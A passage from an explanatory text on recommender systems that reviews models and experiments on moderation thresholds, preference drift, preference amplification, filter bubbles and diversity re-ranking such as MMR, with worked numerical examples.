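A threshold that is too strict is worse than a moderate one. With ten creators, δ = 0.9 and quadratic costs, the highest workable threshold is just under 0.30. If the platform sets it there and the game is long enough, the only equilibrium has every creator supplying exactly that effort at every step except the last. If the threshold is 0.40, the effort cost of complying is 0.16 and the return is 0.09, so creators do better by making worthless content and accepting removal.

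Creators in this model stop exactly at the threshold, just as they move right up to the line in Zuckerberg's account of borderline content. But this rule sets a minimum for quality itself, whereas a ban on violence limits one harm and leaves everything else to the engagement score. When the model allows for different kinds of content, a single standard also makes all creators produce the same kind, which serves users with varied tastes badly. Hu and colleagues show that separate standards for different creators can avoid this, and can achieve the highest possible user welfare when there are at least as many creators as types of user and creators lose very little by making a moderate effort.

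The platform needs to observe every creator's effort at each step, including creators it did not recommend. Extending the penalties to a platform that learns only from what it shows is an open problem. A platform that could measure quality this well could also rank by it. In the model, however, ranking by quality alone would not be enough, because slow learning would still discourage effort.

Meta's rules contain a rough equivalent. *Content posted by repeat violators of our policies* states that the company expects people to change their behaviour after violations or certain demotions, and that it applies stricter demotions if they don't. The penalty follows the account, as in the model, but the rules mostly punish specific faults rather than require a general level of quality. The policy also covers people who open several accounts to evade enforcement. In the model, removal is permanent,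 and the threat of it sustains creators' effort. If accounts are easy to replace, a creator can make poor content, lose the account and start again.

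## Harm that remains when the filter is perfect and users' tastes change

Even if a filter catches every violation and creators find no way round it, users can still find harmful content on other sites. The recommendations they accept may affect how much they want that content, through preference drift, which is a change in a user's tastes caused by what the user sees and consumes. If this drift occurs, a platform that never recommends anything harmful can still lead its users to consume more harmful content.

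In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) model users whose tastes change. They assume perfect filtering from the start and ask whether the recommender still affects harm.

### A recommender that never shows harmful items

At each step of the model, a platform recommends one or more allowed items. The user either accepts one or makes an "organic" choice from all available content, on or off the platform. Harmful items exist only off the platform, so users reach them only through organic choices.

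A list of numbers v describes each item's features, and a matching list u, the user's profile, describes how much the user likes each feature. An item's score is

score = exp(v · u)

where v · u multiplies each feature by the user's liking for it and adds up the results. If the platform recommends a single item with score s, the user accepts it with probability

s / (s + c)

where a larger constant c means that users turn down more recommendations. After turning one down, the user picks each item with a probability proportional to its score, so

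probability of harm = (1 − acceptance) × (total score of harmful items / total score of all items)

Two assumptions probably exaggerate this probability: that users who turn down a recommendation always consume something else instead of stopping, and that a harmful video on an obscure website is as easy to find as a popular film. But there is evidence that people reach harmful content by other routes. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West note in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* that automated audits that blindly follow recommendations end up at extreme content, while studies of real users suggest that people mostly reach it in other ways, such as through other websites.

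### Why engagement is safe when tastes are fixed

Let r be the harmful items' share of the total score. A platform that wants clicks but penalises harm with weight λ maximises

acceptance − λ × harm = acceptance × (1 + λr) − λr

If tastes are fixed, nothing the platform recommends can change r. Raising acceptance then always raises the objective, whatever the value of λ, because each accepted recommendation removes one opportunity to choose something harmful. Chee and colleagues' first theorem is that the platform should therefore recommend the allowed items with the highest scores, exactly as it would if it were maximising only clicks.

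For a fixed filter, this is about as favourable a result as one could hope for. Harm falls in a straight line as acceptance rises, so acceptance is an unhackable proxy for avoiding harm, in Skalse and colleagues' sense. (It may still be a poor proxy for other parts of true value.)

The theorem also implies that if engineers add a penalty for harm but treat users' tastes as fixed, the penalty does not change what the platform recommends.

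### When tastes move towards what people consume

If consumption changes the profile u, it also changes r, and the argument no longer holds. An invented example shows how, using a single feature v, such as how violent a video is. The platform can recommend X (v = 1) or Y (v = 0), and a harmful item H (v = 2) exists elsewhere. The user starts at u = 0.5, and c is 10.

At first, X has a score of e^0.5 = 1.65, Y has 1 and H has e^1 = 2.72, so H's share of the total is 0.506. The user accepts X with probability 1.65 / 11.65 = 0.14 and Y with probability 1 / 11 = 0.09. Harm is 0.86 × 0.506 = 0.435 under X and 0.91 × 0.506 = 0.460 under Y. Recommending X therefore leads to higher acceptance and less harm, as the theorem requires.

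Now suppose the user's profile drifts all the way to the recommended item, so u becomes 1 under X and 0 under Y. This simplification ignores the influence of everything else the user consumes.

| | Recommend X | Recommend Y |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance at first | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Acceptance after drift | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Harm at first | 0.435 | 0.460 |
| Harm after drift | 0.523 | 0.303 |

Under X, the user comes to like violence more, and H's share of the total score rises to 0.665. Acceptance rises by half, but not enough to offset H's larger share. Proxy reward and harm to users both increase, so over-optimisation occurs with a perfect filter. The rejection rate stays at zero throughout.

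A short test would not reveal the mistake either. If the platform switches a user from X to Y after the drift to u = 1, harm first rises from 0.523 to 0.605, because the user finds Y dull and looks elsewhere. It falls to 0.303 only after the user's tastes have moved back.

### How much the example depends on full drift

In Chee and colleagues' own model, everything a user consumes affects the profile, including organic choices, and the user's innate tastes u₀ pull it back. After the user consumes item v, the new profile is

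w·u₀ + a·v + (1 − a − w)·u

where w is the pull of innate tastes and a is the pull of the item. (The model follows the average of this expression over the user's possible choices.) In their experiments w is 0.15, and a is 0.5 for harmless items and 0.25 for harmful ones. These values make drift very fast. A user who starts at u = u₀ = 0.5 and consumes X moves to 0.75, halfway to X, after a single item.

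With these weights, harm settles at about 0.53 under X and 0.60 under Y, so the ranking no longer reverses and X remains the better choice. Users accept so few recommendations that their organic choices largely determine their tastes, and the profile ends up near 1 in both cases.

The reversal returns if users accept recommendations more often and the safer item pulls tastes further from harm. Suppose c is 1 instead of 10, and Y is a gentle video with v = −1, which makes violence less appealing. At first, harm is 0.21 under X and 0.34 under Y. Once the profile settles, harm is 0.19 under X and 0.07 under Y, but users accept X 72% of the time and Y only 60%. A platform that maximised clicks would still choose X in the long run.

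Preference drift makes engagement harmful only if the items that attract the most clicks bring users' tastes closer to harmful content than some available alternative would.

### Updating recommendations and tastes in turn

To choose recommendations with drift in mind, a platform has to know where tastes will end up. In Chee and colleagues' model, a settled profile ū satisfies

ū = [ w·u₀ + Σ a(v)·p(v)·v ] / [ w + Σ a(v)·p(v) ]

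where p(v) is the probability that the user consumes item v by either route, and a(v) is that item's pull. This is a weighted average of innate tastes and consumed items. It can't usually be solved directly, because p(v) itself depends on ū. Their second theorem gives a condition under which exactly one settled profile exists and repeated substitution finds it. The condition is very strict. With the weights above, 100 items, 12 features and a u₀ of length 1, every item's list of features would need a length below about 0.0004, which would make almost all scores equal. Still, the calculation converged in all of their experiments.

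An obvious method is for the platform to alternate between finding the best recommendations for current tastes and working out how those recommendations will change tastes. Chee and colleagues prove in their third theorem that the result can be arbitrarily bad. Each time the platform chooses recommendations, it treats tastes as fixed, so by the first theorem it picks the highest-scoring items and λ has no effect.

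Their proof uses two allowed items that the user initially likes almost equally. The slightly more popular one resembles the harmful item in every feature the user does not yet care about, and the other is its opposite in those features. The alternating method picks the first item for its tiny advantage. The user's tastes then move towards the features it shares with the harmful item, so the first item wins by more in the next round and the method stops there. Had the platform recommended the other item, acceptance would have been nearly the same and harm negligible. (The loss is "arbitrarily" large only because λ has no upper limit, since the difference in the probability of harm can't exceed 1.)

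De Pasquale and colleagues make the related point that a fairness correction imposed on a recommender at one point in time may not last, because the feedback that produced the disparity continues.

Chee and colleagues' remedy is to calculate how a small change in recommendations affects the objective by both routes:

total effect = effect with tastes held fixed + effect through the change in settled tastes

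They then adjust the recommendations step by step to improve the total. A content filter can't do this, because it judges what an item contains. In the example, X breaks no rule, and whether it does harm depends on the user's tastes and on what else the platform could recommend. The remedy is closer to methods that change the training objective to penalise a policy for shifting preferences.

### The test on film ratings

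Chee and colleagues tested four policies on the MovieLens film ratings. They counted a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" in any of five categories, such as violence or profanity. For each of five genres, they took the 100 films with the most ratings and 100 users, and estimated the films' features and the users' innate tastes from the ratings. They then used the model to simulate the users' choices and drift. The platform recommended one film at a time, and λ was 100.

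The gradient policy takes drift into account in the way just described. The alternating policy updates recommendations and tastes in turn, the fixed-taste policy recommends the best film for the user's innate tastes, and the random policy ignores tastes. The table shows the probability of harm after tastes settle:

| Genre | Gradient | Alternating | Fixed-taste | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 5.5% | 7.0% | 7.1% | 16.2% |
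| Adventure | 4.1% | 4.5% | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| Comedy | 4.5% | 5.4% | 6.2% | 11.6% |
| Fantasy | 3.4% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 8.2% |
| Science fiction | 3.7% | 5.5% | 5.4% | 12.9% |

The paper reports that its policies perform "up to 77% better". This figure compares the gradient policy with random recommendations in science fiction, using the policy's objective (acceptance minus 100 times harm). The improvement over the fixed-taste policy is 37%. In fantasy, the gradient and alternating policies score almost the same.

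In every genre, most of the reduction in harm comes from ordinary ranking by taste. For science fiction, the fixed-taste policy cuts harm from 12.9% to 5.4%, and allowing for drift lowers it to 3.7%. Following the first theorem therefore works fairly well here, even though its assumption is false. But allowing for drift is still worthwhile, because it removes another 15 to 31% of the fixed-taste policy's harm, depending on the genre.

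The gradient policy usually gained clicks as well. Users accepted its science fiction recommendations 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the fixed-taste policy. Changing λ barely affected its acceptance rate or harm, and it did less harm than the other policies even with λ at zero. So on this data, maximising clicks over the long run would also have reduced harm, which came mainly from ignoring the future effects of recommendations.

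These results favour the gradient policy because the simulated users behave exactly as it assumes. Its advantage shrank when innate tastes had a stronger pull, and it disappeared when harmful items became attractive enough relative to harmless ones. Chee and colleagues also chose c for each genre to make harm common enough to matter, so the percentages can't be used as estimates for a real platform.

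### Preference amplification

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues at Harvard and Facebook, 2021) presents an earlier model in which users have no innate tastes to pull them back. The recommender gives each item a score s and uses it to predict how likely the user is to like the item. It shows items with probabilities proportional to exp(β × s), where β is the optimisation strength, as in the worked example with 24 items.

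They assume that users like items with positive scores slightly more than the system predicts, and items with negative scores slightly less. The size of this drift is proportional to

s × e^(−s²)

so it is largest for items on which the user has a mild opinion and fades as the opinion becomes firm. At a middling sensitivity, a user whom the system expects to like an item 67% of the time likes it about 83% of the time. The system learns from this and raises its prediction, but the user's liking then exceeds the new prediction too.

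Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items vary in every feature, the user's estimated tastes grow stronger at every step. These tastes could stay the same only if the user were completely indifferent, and any slight preference moves the user away from that point. In simulations, items split into those the user almost certainly liked and those the user almost certainly didn't. Higher values of β concentrated recommendations more quickly on items that matched the user's initial tastes.

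The conclusion that amplification continues indefinitely follows closely from the assumption that users' liking always stays ahead of the system's prediction. In Chee and colleagues' model, innate tastes limit how far a profile moves, so it can settle. The result therefore depends on a modelling choice that neither paper tests on real users.

A further simulation examined incomplete removal, using 100,000 items, 1% of them problematic, and users who were interested in such items from the start. When the researchers cut the problematic share to 0.1%, as a filter that catches 90% of these items would, the probability of recommending one of the remaining items still rose over time. The system first recommended permitted items with similar features, which acted as a "bridge" to the problematic ones. A perfect filter would stop the platform from recommending problematic items, but in Chee and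 colleagues' model users can still move on to them elsewhere.

### The live test at Facebook

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on one of Facebook's video recommenders. They selected users for whom a classifier had flagged more than 25% of the videos shown over a week as containing borderline nudity. For the treated users, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. The experiment lasted three weeks, with 37,000 users in each group. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), a summary of the work, adds that the platform was already filtering out videos that broke its rules, so the test measured the effect of demotion on top of a hard filter.

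Treated users saw fewer borderline videos than the control group, and the gap widened over time. Their likes, comments and other interactions across all content rose by up to 2%. This suggests that the recommender had been showing these users so much borderline content that it reduced even their engagement.

The test is weaker evidence about whether users' tastes changed. Cutting a video's score by 90% reduces how often people see it whether or not their tastes change, and the gap could have widened because the recommender learned from the new clicks. The researchers reported no measure of what users wanted after the experiment. The demotion also applied only to people with a particular viewing history, so it wasn't a pure content rule.

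### Do real users' tastes drift?

The main objection to these models is that they assume drift instead of observing it. Chee and colleagues acknowledge that one can't tell from logs how users would have reacted to recommendations they never received. They leave other forms of drift, such as users' tastes moving away from what they have seen, to future work.

A large recent experiment supports the objection. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, replaced the ranked feed with random posts for 2 million users of an Indian short-video platform and compared them with 6 million others. Users who had seen few toxic posts (abusive political posts aimed at minorities) before the change now saw about 13 in a month instead of 10, but they did not share more of them. Among those who had seen the most, views of toxic posts fell by 49%, but shares fell by only 34%. A survey found no difference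 in political attitudes between the groups and was precise enough to rule out a change of five percentage points.

Kalra concludes that tastes are largely fixed, but three extra posts a month is a weak test of whether exposure changes people. A shift in attitude of one point a month would be too small for the survey to detect, yet it would total twelve points in a year. Her model estimates that a 1% cut in exposure reduces toxic sharing by only 0.16%, but it assumes fixed preferences, so this estimate can't settle whether exposure changes them. The experiment does support another part of Chee and colleagues' model, because the most affected users sought out posts that the random feed did not show them and reported spending more time on other apps.

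Longer records of real tastes are hard to find. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a news app, covered recommendations and clicks from January to June 2026. Users had stated their interests when they joined and could revise them later, but the app stored only each user's current version. Researchers can use such data to see what people clicked on, but not whether their stated interests changed before or after the recommendations did.

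Even a lasting change in behaviour may not be a change in tastes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that, between 1 and 5 a.m., raised the ranking of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, overall use rose by 2.18% during the campaign week, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. The paper's explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it, and the campaign supplied the missing data.

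Tastes can also appear to change because people are learning what they like. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer whose true preferences are fixed but who has to discover them by trying things. If the items on offer always combine the same features, the consumer can't tell which feature they enjoy, and their stated preferences can shift or contradict each other. Someone who has watched only violent comedies may not know whether they enjoyed the violence or the jokes.

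These explanations have different consequences for a perfect filter. If only the recommender's estimates have changed, a user who leaves the platform makes the same choices as before, and the first theorem still applies. A user who has learned about their own tastes or acquired new ones will also choose differently on other sites, where the filter has no effect. Telling these cases apart requires tracking people's choices outside the recommender, which none of the experiments described here did in detail.

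Users who notice drift may resist it. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who consume less of what a platform offers to control how far their opinions move. In that model, the platform prefers passive users because it profits from consumption. In Chee and colleagues' model, however, users who turn down recommendations make organic choices, which can include harmful items.

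Another reply doesn't depend on settling how tastes change. *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender that balances clicks against polarisation without a known model of drift. It estimates users' opinions from their clicks, estimates how those opinions respond to recommendations, and adjusts the recommendations to match. If tastes don't respond, such a system could in principle learn that too. The design still assumes that opinions follow some stable process and settle before each new recommendation, and the paper's tests use only simulated users whose opinions do drift.

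## Diversity re-ranking and filter bubbles

A feed can also narrow when users' tastes don't change, because a recommender learns only from the items it has shown. This narrowing is called a filter bubble and is unrelated to content filters. A common remedy is a re-ranker that makes each list more varied.

### How a feed narrows itself

The policy shows a user some items, and the user clicks on a few of them. Engineers retrain the policy on those clicks. The new policy shows more of what the user clicked on and less of everything else, so the next round of data covers a narrower range of items.

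In an invented example, a user enjoys cooking and football videos equally and clicks on half of each. The policy shows ten of each and happens to get six clicks on cooking and four on football. It now estimates click rates of 60% and 40%, so it fills the feed with cooking. As data accumulate, the estimate for cooking falls to the correct 50%. The estimate for football stays at 40% because the policy no longer shows any football. The user may never see football again, though their tastes have not changed.

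Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, distinguish filter bubbles, in which the system selects a limited range of content, from echo chambers, in which repeated exposure changes the user's interest. They call a user's interest degenerate if its distance from its starting point has no upper limit. In the weak form, interest makes ever larger excursions but can return in between, while in the strong form it moves away permanently.

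Interest in an endlessly repeated item provably degenerates weakly if it always has some chance of rising further when above a certain level, and some chance of falling further when below it. Even a user whose interest nearly always returns to normal can meet this mild condition, so weak degeneracy may be harmless in practice. Strong degeneracy also requires that single steps have a maximum size and that, at the extremes, the average step moves interest outwards by more than some fixed amount.

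In their simulation, a recommender chose five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps, and each click or missed click slightly changed the user's interest in that item. Four of the five recommenders quickly narrowed to the same five items. The fastest had advance information about which items changed interest most, and the next fastest had perfect information about the user's current interests. Two learning algorithms that sometimes tried uncertain items were slower. Choosing at random was slowest, but interests still drifted apart. Better predictions therefore sped up the narrowing. A little random noise made the recommender with perfect information about current interests narrow even faster, because the noise led it to items that changed interest more quickly.

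As one remedy, Jiang and colleagues discuss a fixed limit on how often the system may show a user the same item. A finite stock of items would eventually run out under this limit, so the stock has to grow at least in proportion to time. A video platform meets this condition when each item is a single clip. But their items can also stand for whole categories, and thousands of new boxing clips a day do not increase the number of categories.

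Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated the loop without any change in users' tastes. They used a MovieLens dataset with about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender on 80% of the ratings and gave every user a list of recommended films. Simulated users then picked films from their lists, mostly near the top, and the researchers added the resulting ratings to the data for the next round.

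If the data hold N ratings of films with average popularity P, and users add K ratings of recommended films whose average popularity is higher by θ, the new average is

P + K·θ / (N + K)

Adding 10,000 ratings to a million, all for films that have 500 more ratings than average, raises popularity by about 5 in one round. The next round starts from the higher figure. The formula assumes that the recommender already favours popular films, as all three recommenders in the simulation did. With each of them, the recommended films became more popular over time, and the share of the catalogue that appeared in anyone's list shrank.

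Users' recorded tastes also became more alike. Men had supplied three quarters of the ratings, and women's recorded tastes moved further from their starting point than men's did, towards the initial average of all users. Mansoury and colleagues stress that only the record of users' tastes changed. They expected methods that reduce popularity bias to slow the feedback loop, but did not test this.

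### What a diversity re-ranker does

A widely used rule for diversity re-ranking is maximal marginal relevance, or MMR, which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein introduced for search results in 1998. *Max-Sum Diversification, Monotone Submodular Functions and Dynamic Updates* (2012) gives their formula, which balances a document's similarity to the query against its similarity to documents already chosen. In a recommender, as *Ranking Across Different Content Types* (2024) explains, the policy's score replaces similarity to the query:

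MMR score of x = λ × score(x) − (1 − λ) × (similarity of x to the items already chosen)

The re-ranker puts the item with the highest score in the first slot. For each later slot, it recalculates the MMR scores of the remaining items and picks the item with the highest. Carbonell and Goldstein measure similarity to the closest item already chosen, but engineers can use other measures. For a feed of music and podcasts, *Ranking Across Different Content Types* uses the share of chosen items that have the same type as the candidate. After two podcasts and one song, another podcast has a similarity of 0.67 and another song 0.33.

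Suppose the policy scores a boxing match at 0.9, boxing highlights at 0.8 and a soup recipe at 0.6. The match comes first. The table shows the competition for the second slot:

| Video | Policy's score | Similarity to the match | MMR score, λ = 0.5 | MMR score, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing highlights | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.05 | 0.63 |
| Soup recipe | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

With λ at 0.5, the recipe moves up to second place, and with λ at 0.9, the order doesn't change. The switch happens at λ = 0.8. The right setting is harder to find in real systems. *Vector Retrieval with Similarity and Diversity* (2024) points out that changing λ has a less predictable effect when many numbers describe each item.

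Like a demotion that multiplies scores, MMR can be overcome by a large enough score. If similarity runs from 0 to 1, the penalty can't exceed 1 − λ, but nothing in the formula limits the score. Suppose the match scored 2 and the highlights 1.5. With λ at 0.5, the highlights would have an MMR score of 0.30 and take the second slot ahead of the recipe. Scores as large as Facebook's once were would make the penalty negligible unless engineers rescaled them first. Ziegler and colleagues avoided this problem in 2005 with a method that, according to *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), uses only the order of items.

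A re-ranker also can't add a topic that no candidate covers. Kiyohara, Khanna and Joachims, in *Off-Policy Learning for Diversity-aware Candidate Retrieval in Two-stage Decisions*, trace this problem to candidate generators that summarise each user as a single set of preferences. Someone who likes both opera and motor racing may get candidates that suit an average of the two. They propose learning several sets of preferences per user and building variety into the candidate set, which makes diversification part of the learned policy instead of a fixed rule.

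Calibrated re-ranking is designed to match the mix in the user's history, rather than to make items as unlike each other as possible. If 70% of a user's listening is rock and 30% is jazz, a list of ten songs should have about seven rock and three jazz.

Recommendations have to match each user's tastes, not just the average across users. In *Oh, Behave!*, Lesota, Geiger and Walder (2024) simulated a feedback loop in music recommendation and found that models which preserved the average shares of local and American music did not necessarily calibrate them by country. If one listener plays 80% local music and another plays 20%, for instance, giving each of them 50% would preserve the average but suit neither. Most of the tested models also reduced the share of local music, which in the long run most affected listeners in less represented countries such as Finland.

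If a calibrated re-ranker's target comes from recent clicks and the feed has already narrowed, the re-ranker will reproduce the narrow mix. A target from before the narrowing avoids this but does not reflect any real change in taste since then.

### Whether the effect survives retraining

A fixed re-ranker doesn't learn, but the feed it produces becomes training data for the next policy. If users click on a soup recipe that the re-ranker moved up, the retrained policy will rank recipes higher by itself. If they ignore it, the policy learns that recipes are a poor choice, and the re-ranker has to make the same correction after each retraining.

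The first outcome occurred in a music simulation. Before running it, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021, *Break the Loop*) interviewed nine artists, who agreed that recommenders should give women more exposure, though some wanted the change to be gradual. On listening records from 112,291 Last.fm users, a standard recommender gave women 25.4% of its recommendations, about the same as their share of past listening, but the first woman in a list appeared on average six places below the first man.

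In each of 20 rounds, the re-ranker moved every male artist down by a fixed number of places, simulated users played the whole top ten, and the researchers retrained the recommender. Moving men down seven places raised women's share to almost 2 percentage points above their share of past listening, and moving them down 20 places raised it to more than 6 points above. Accuracy, measured against what users had really played, fell by an average of 4.9% with the seven-place move and 15.0% with the 20-place move.

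The best evidence of a lasting effect is that the re-ranker had to move fewer items in later rounds, because the recommender had started to rank women higher on its own. The rejection rate of a policy trained behind a filter falls in a similar way, but here the fall reflects a change the designers wanted, and users see that change in the feed. The re-ranker stayed on throughout, so the simulation can't show how long the change would last without it.

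The assumption that users play everything they are offered is generous, since it turns all of the extra exposure into training data. *It's Not You, It's Me* (Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer, 2024) compared it with three others. In the first, users play each item with a probability of one half. The second adds a 30% chance of stopping after each item. In the third, users are 10% more likely to play items by men. The study covered 78,021 users, two recommenders and five rounds of retraining.

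The choice of re-ranker affected women's exposure much more than the model of user behaviour did. Moving men down by seven places worked best. Moving just the first woman to the top worked better than a statistical rule with a target of half the list. That rule changes a list only when the shortfall of women is statistically significant, so at the common 5% level it would leave a list with two women in ten unchanged. Exposure changed little from round to round, so the re-rankers' effect lasted while they ran but did not build up. The researchers measured the lists after re-ranking, so the results reveal little about what the recommenders themselves had learned. The paper also cites a field study at Spotify by Epps-Darling and colleagues, in which recommending more tracks by women led to a continuing rise in how often users chose such tracks unprompted.

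Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*, found a much weaker effect. They simulated a 1,000-member social network that recommends connections. The majority group, 65% of members, started with 30% more connections per member than the minority. Without intervention, this lead grew to 60% over 2,500 steps, and the majority received 75.5% of the exposure in recommendations.

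A rule that equalised exposure brought the majority's share down to 66.3%, close to its share of members. The gap in connections still grew, but more slowly. Minority members, who had started with about 26 connections, ended with roughly two more on average than they would have without the rule. A second rule equalised the expected number of new connections from being recommended. It slowed the gap's growth further, but the majority still received 68.7% of new connections, because its members asked for recommendations more often and accepted more of them.

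Akpinar and colleagues did not retrain the model that scores pairs of members, but its scores rise with the number of connections people already have, so earlier suggestions still affect later ones by changing the network. They also analysed a simpler model in which each newcomer makes one connection. If people accept a suggestion from their own group with probability 0.7 and from the other group with probability 0.3, their formulas give a 35% minority about 32.2% of connections in the long run without the equal-exposure rule and 33.3% with it, which closes about 40% of the gap between the group's share of connections and its 35% share of members.

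The studies differ in how much of the extra exposure turns into clicks, plays or connections. In the 2021 music simulation all of it did, so the recommender soon learned to make the recommendations the re-ranker was imposing. In the social network, people who already had many connections gained more from the same exposure. A diversity rule on a real feed will probably have a lasting effect only on topics that users like once they see them. For other topics, the rule has to keep counteracting the recommender.

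### When creators adapt as well

Creators respond to recommendations too, and this can reverse the long-run effect of diversity methods. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) represents each user and creator as a direction in feature space. After a recommendation, a user's direction moves towards a creator they like and away from one they dislike. A creator's direction moves towards users who like their work and away from those who don't.

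They prove that if every creator always has at least some minimum chance of reaching every user, and the changes at each step are small enough, everyone eventually ends up in a single cluster or in two opposite ones. Almost any state can reach such an outcome through some finite series of recommendations, and the minimum chance ensures that such a series eventually occurs. Once the system reaches one of these outcomes, it can't leave.

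The proof gives no useful estimate of how quickly polarisation occurs. With 50 creators, 100 users and moderate personalisation, as in the simulations, it guarantees only that a given set of recommendations has at least a 1 in 10²⁵⁷ chance of occurring in one step. The simulations are more informative about speed, because polarisation appeared in nearly all of them within 1,000 steps.

Two common diversity methods meet the theorem's conditions. One shows a small share of items at random, which gives every creator a minimum chance of reaching each user. The other adds a bonus for items unlike those the user saw recently. On MovieLens data, a larger bonus increased the average distance between creators, an apparent improvement, but also increased polarisation. Lin and colleagues suggest that the average distance rose because the two camps had become more equal in size. On their scale, it is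 about 0.36 when the camps are split 90 to 10 and about 1 when they are equal.

Top-k truncation, which recommends only from the k creators who best match each user, worked better. The table shows the results for one level of personalisation. Polarisation is 1 when all creators belong to a single cluster or to two opposite ones.

| Creators available to each user | Variety of a user's recommendations | Relevance | Polarisation |
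|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (all) | 0.42 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 |

Truncation preserves different kinds of creator, but each user sees only one kind, which is a filter bubble in the strictest sense. The variety in the top row is also limited. We would expect its score of 0.42 if users saw their own camp 88% of the time and the opposite camp 12% of the time.

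Top-k truncation excludes the creators who match a user least, so it excludes different creators for different users. But if a hard content filter removed the same creators for everyone, the theorem would still apply to those who remain. A re-ranker such as MMR falls outside the theorem if it is deterministic. Lin and colleagues also found less polarisation when some user features, such as age, could not change, which they suggest may be one reason real platforms are less polarised than their model predicts.

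### How common filter bubbles are

Simulations show that the loop can narrow a feed, but not that it usually does. Areeb, Nadeem and colleagues (2023), in *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems*, reviewed 34 papers (28 selected from an initial 312, and six found in the references of those 28) and concluded confidently that filter bubbles exist. But their table lists only four experimental studies that found bubbles, two that did not, and 27 papers that assumed bubbles exist. (Their text gives somewhat different numbers.) The selection criteria also favoured papers that proposed a remedy, and people who propose a remedy usually already accept that the problem exists.

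One of the two dissenting studies found that the purchases of an online music service's customers became more similar to one another after the customers followed recommendations. The review counts this as evidence against filter bubbles because the audience did not fragment, but Mansoury and colleagues treat growing similarity between users as a harm of the feedback loop. Both readings are reasonable, since each person's feed can narrow while everyone's feeds become more alike. Much of the dispute comes from comparing studies that measure different things.

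Earlier field studies also disagree. As Jiang and colleagues recount, Nguyen and colleagues found in 2014 that MovieLens users saw and rated a narrower range of films over time, but the users' own choices may have caused this. In 2015, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic found that people's choices did more than Facebook's algorithm to create echo chambers. Several studies of online news from 2016 to 2018 found evidence against filter bubbles.

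Two recent field studies support a limited version of the claim. In Kalra's study in India, a random feed roughly halved the number of toxic posts seen by their heaviest viewers and slightly raised the number seen by the lightest, so personalisation had concentrated these posts on the people who already watched them. The effect is large, but it concerns one kind of content and isn't a measure of how varied the feeds were overall.

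Luo, Yao and Zhang's study of a celebrity bedtime campaign suggests the same loop as in the football example. In their explanation, the recommender had shown some users too little celebrity content for them to discover that they liked it. A feed can evidently miss things users would enjoy, but neither study shows how often this happens or how much a diversity re-ranker would help.

### A varied feed can still be over-optimised

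A re-ranker may keep a feed varied without limiting over-optimisation. Suppose a platform has ten topics, each with its own copy of the 24-item stock from the worked example, and a rule gives each topic one of the feed's ten slots. The mix of topics can't narrow, however strongly engineers optimise the policy. But the policy still chooses within each topic by proxy reward, so it comes to favour the item with the misleading title in each one. With the violent items filtered out, average true value rises and then falls as optimisation increases, exactly as it did without the diversity rule.

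MMR also picks the higher-scoring of two items that are equally similar to those already chosen. Suppose the soup recipe that scored 0.6 has a misleading title, and a recipe with an accurate title scores 0.5. If the similarity measure compares only topics, both recipes have a similarity of 0.1 to the boxing match. MMR then picks the misleading recipe because its MMR score is 0.25, compared with 0.20 for the other.

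The result changes if the similarity measure includes the harmful feature. If the boxing match also has a misleading title, and this raises the similarity between it and the misleading recipe to 0.4, the misleading recipe's MMR score falls to 0.10 and the honest recipe ranks above it. But a platform that can detect misleading titles could demote them directly. MMR also doesn't change the first slot, which always goes to the recommender's highest-scoring item.

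Variety protects true value when people value variety itself and the reward leaves it out. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's feed example, setting minimum levels for both diversity and well-being recovered almost all of the remaining loss. A re-ranker can enforce a minimum level of diversity more naturally than a filter that judges posts one at a time. Re-ranking also helps if the worst items all belong to one topic, because limiting that topic limits the harm. But the same limit makes the feed worse if the most engaging topic is also the best one for the user.

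A varied feed also gives the policy better data. In the football example, a rule that kept a few football videos in the feed would have corrected the 40% estimate. This narrows the gap between predicted and actual engagement, but not the gap between engagement and true value.

A re-ranker can address that second gap if it doesn't use engagement to set the final order. *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* (2021) applies MMR to newspaper opinion articles on a given topic, measuring how much their viewpoints differ and scoring relevance by the words in each article instead of by clicks. An article therefore doesn't rank higher at this stage for attracting clicks, but on most platforms a policy trained on engagement still chooses the candidates.

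## What experiments on live feeds have measured

Several research teams have added their own content rules to live feeds. Most had no access to the platforms' systems, so they used browser extensions. When a participant opens Facebook or X on a computer, the extension intercepts the posts the platform sends, a classifier scores their text, and the extension hides or reorders them before they reach the screen. The added filter therefore acts after the learned recommender and the platform's own rules.

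### Four experiments in the browser

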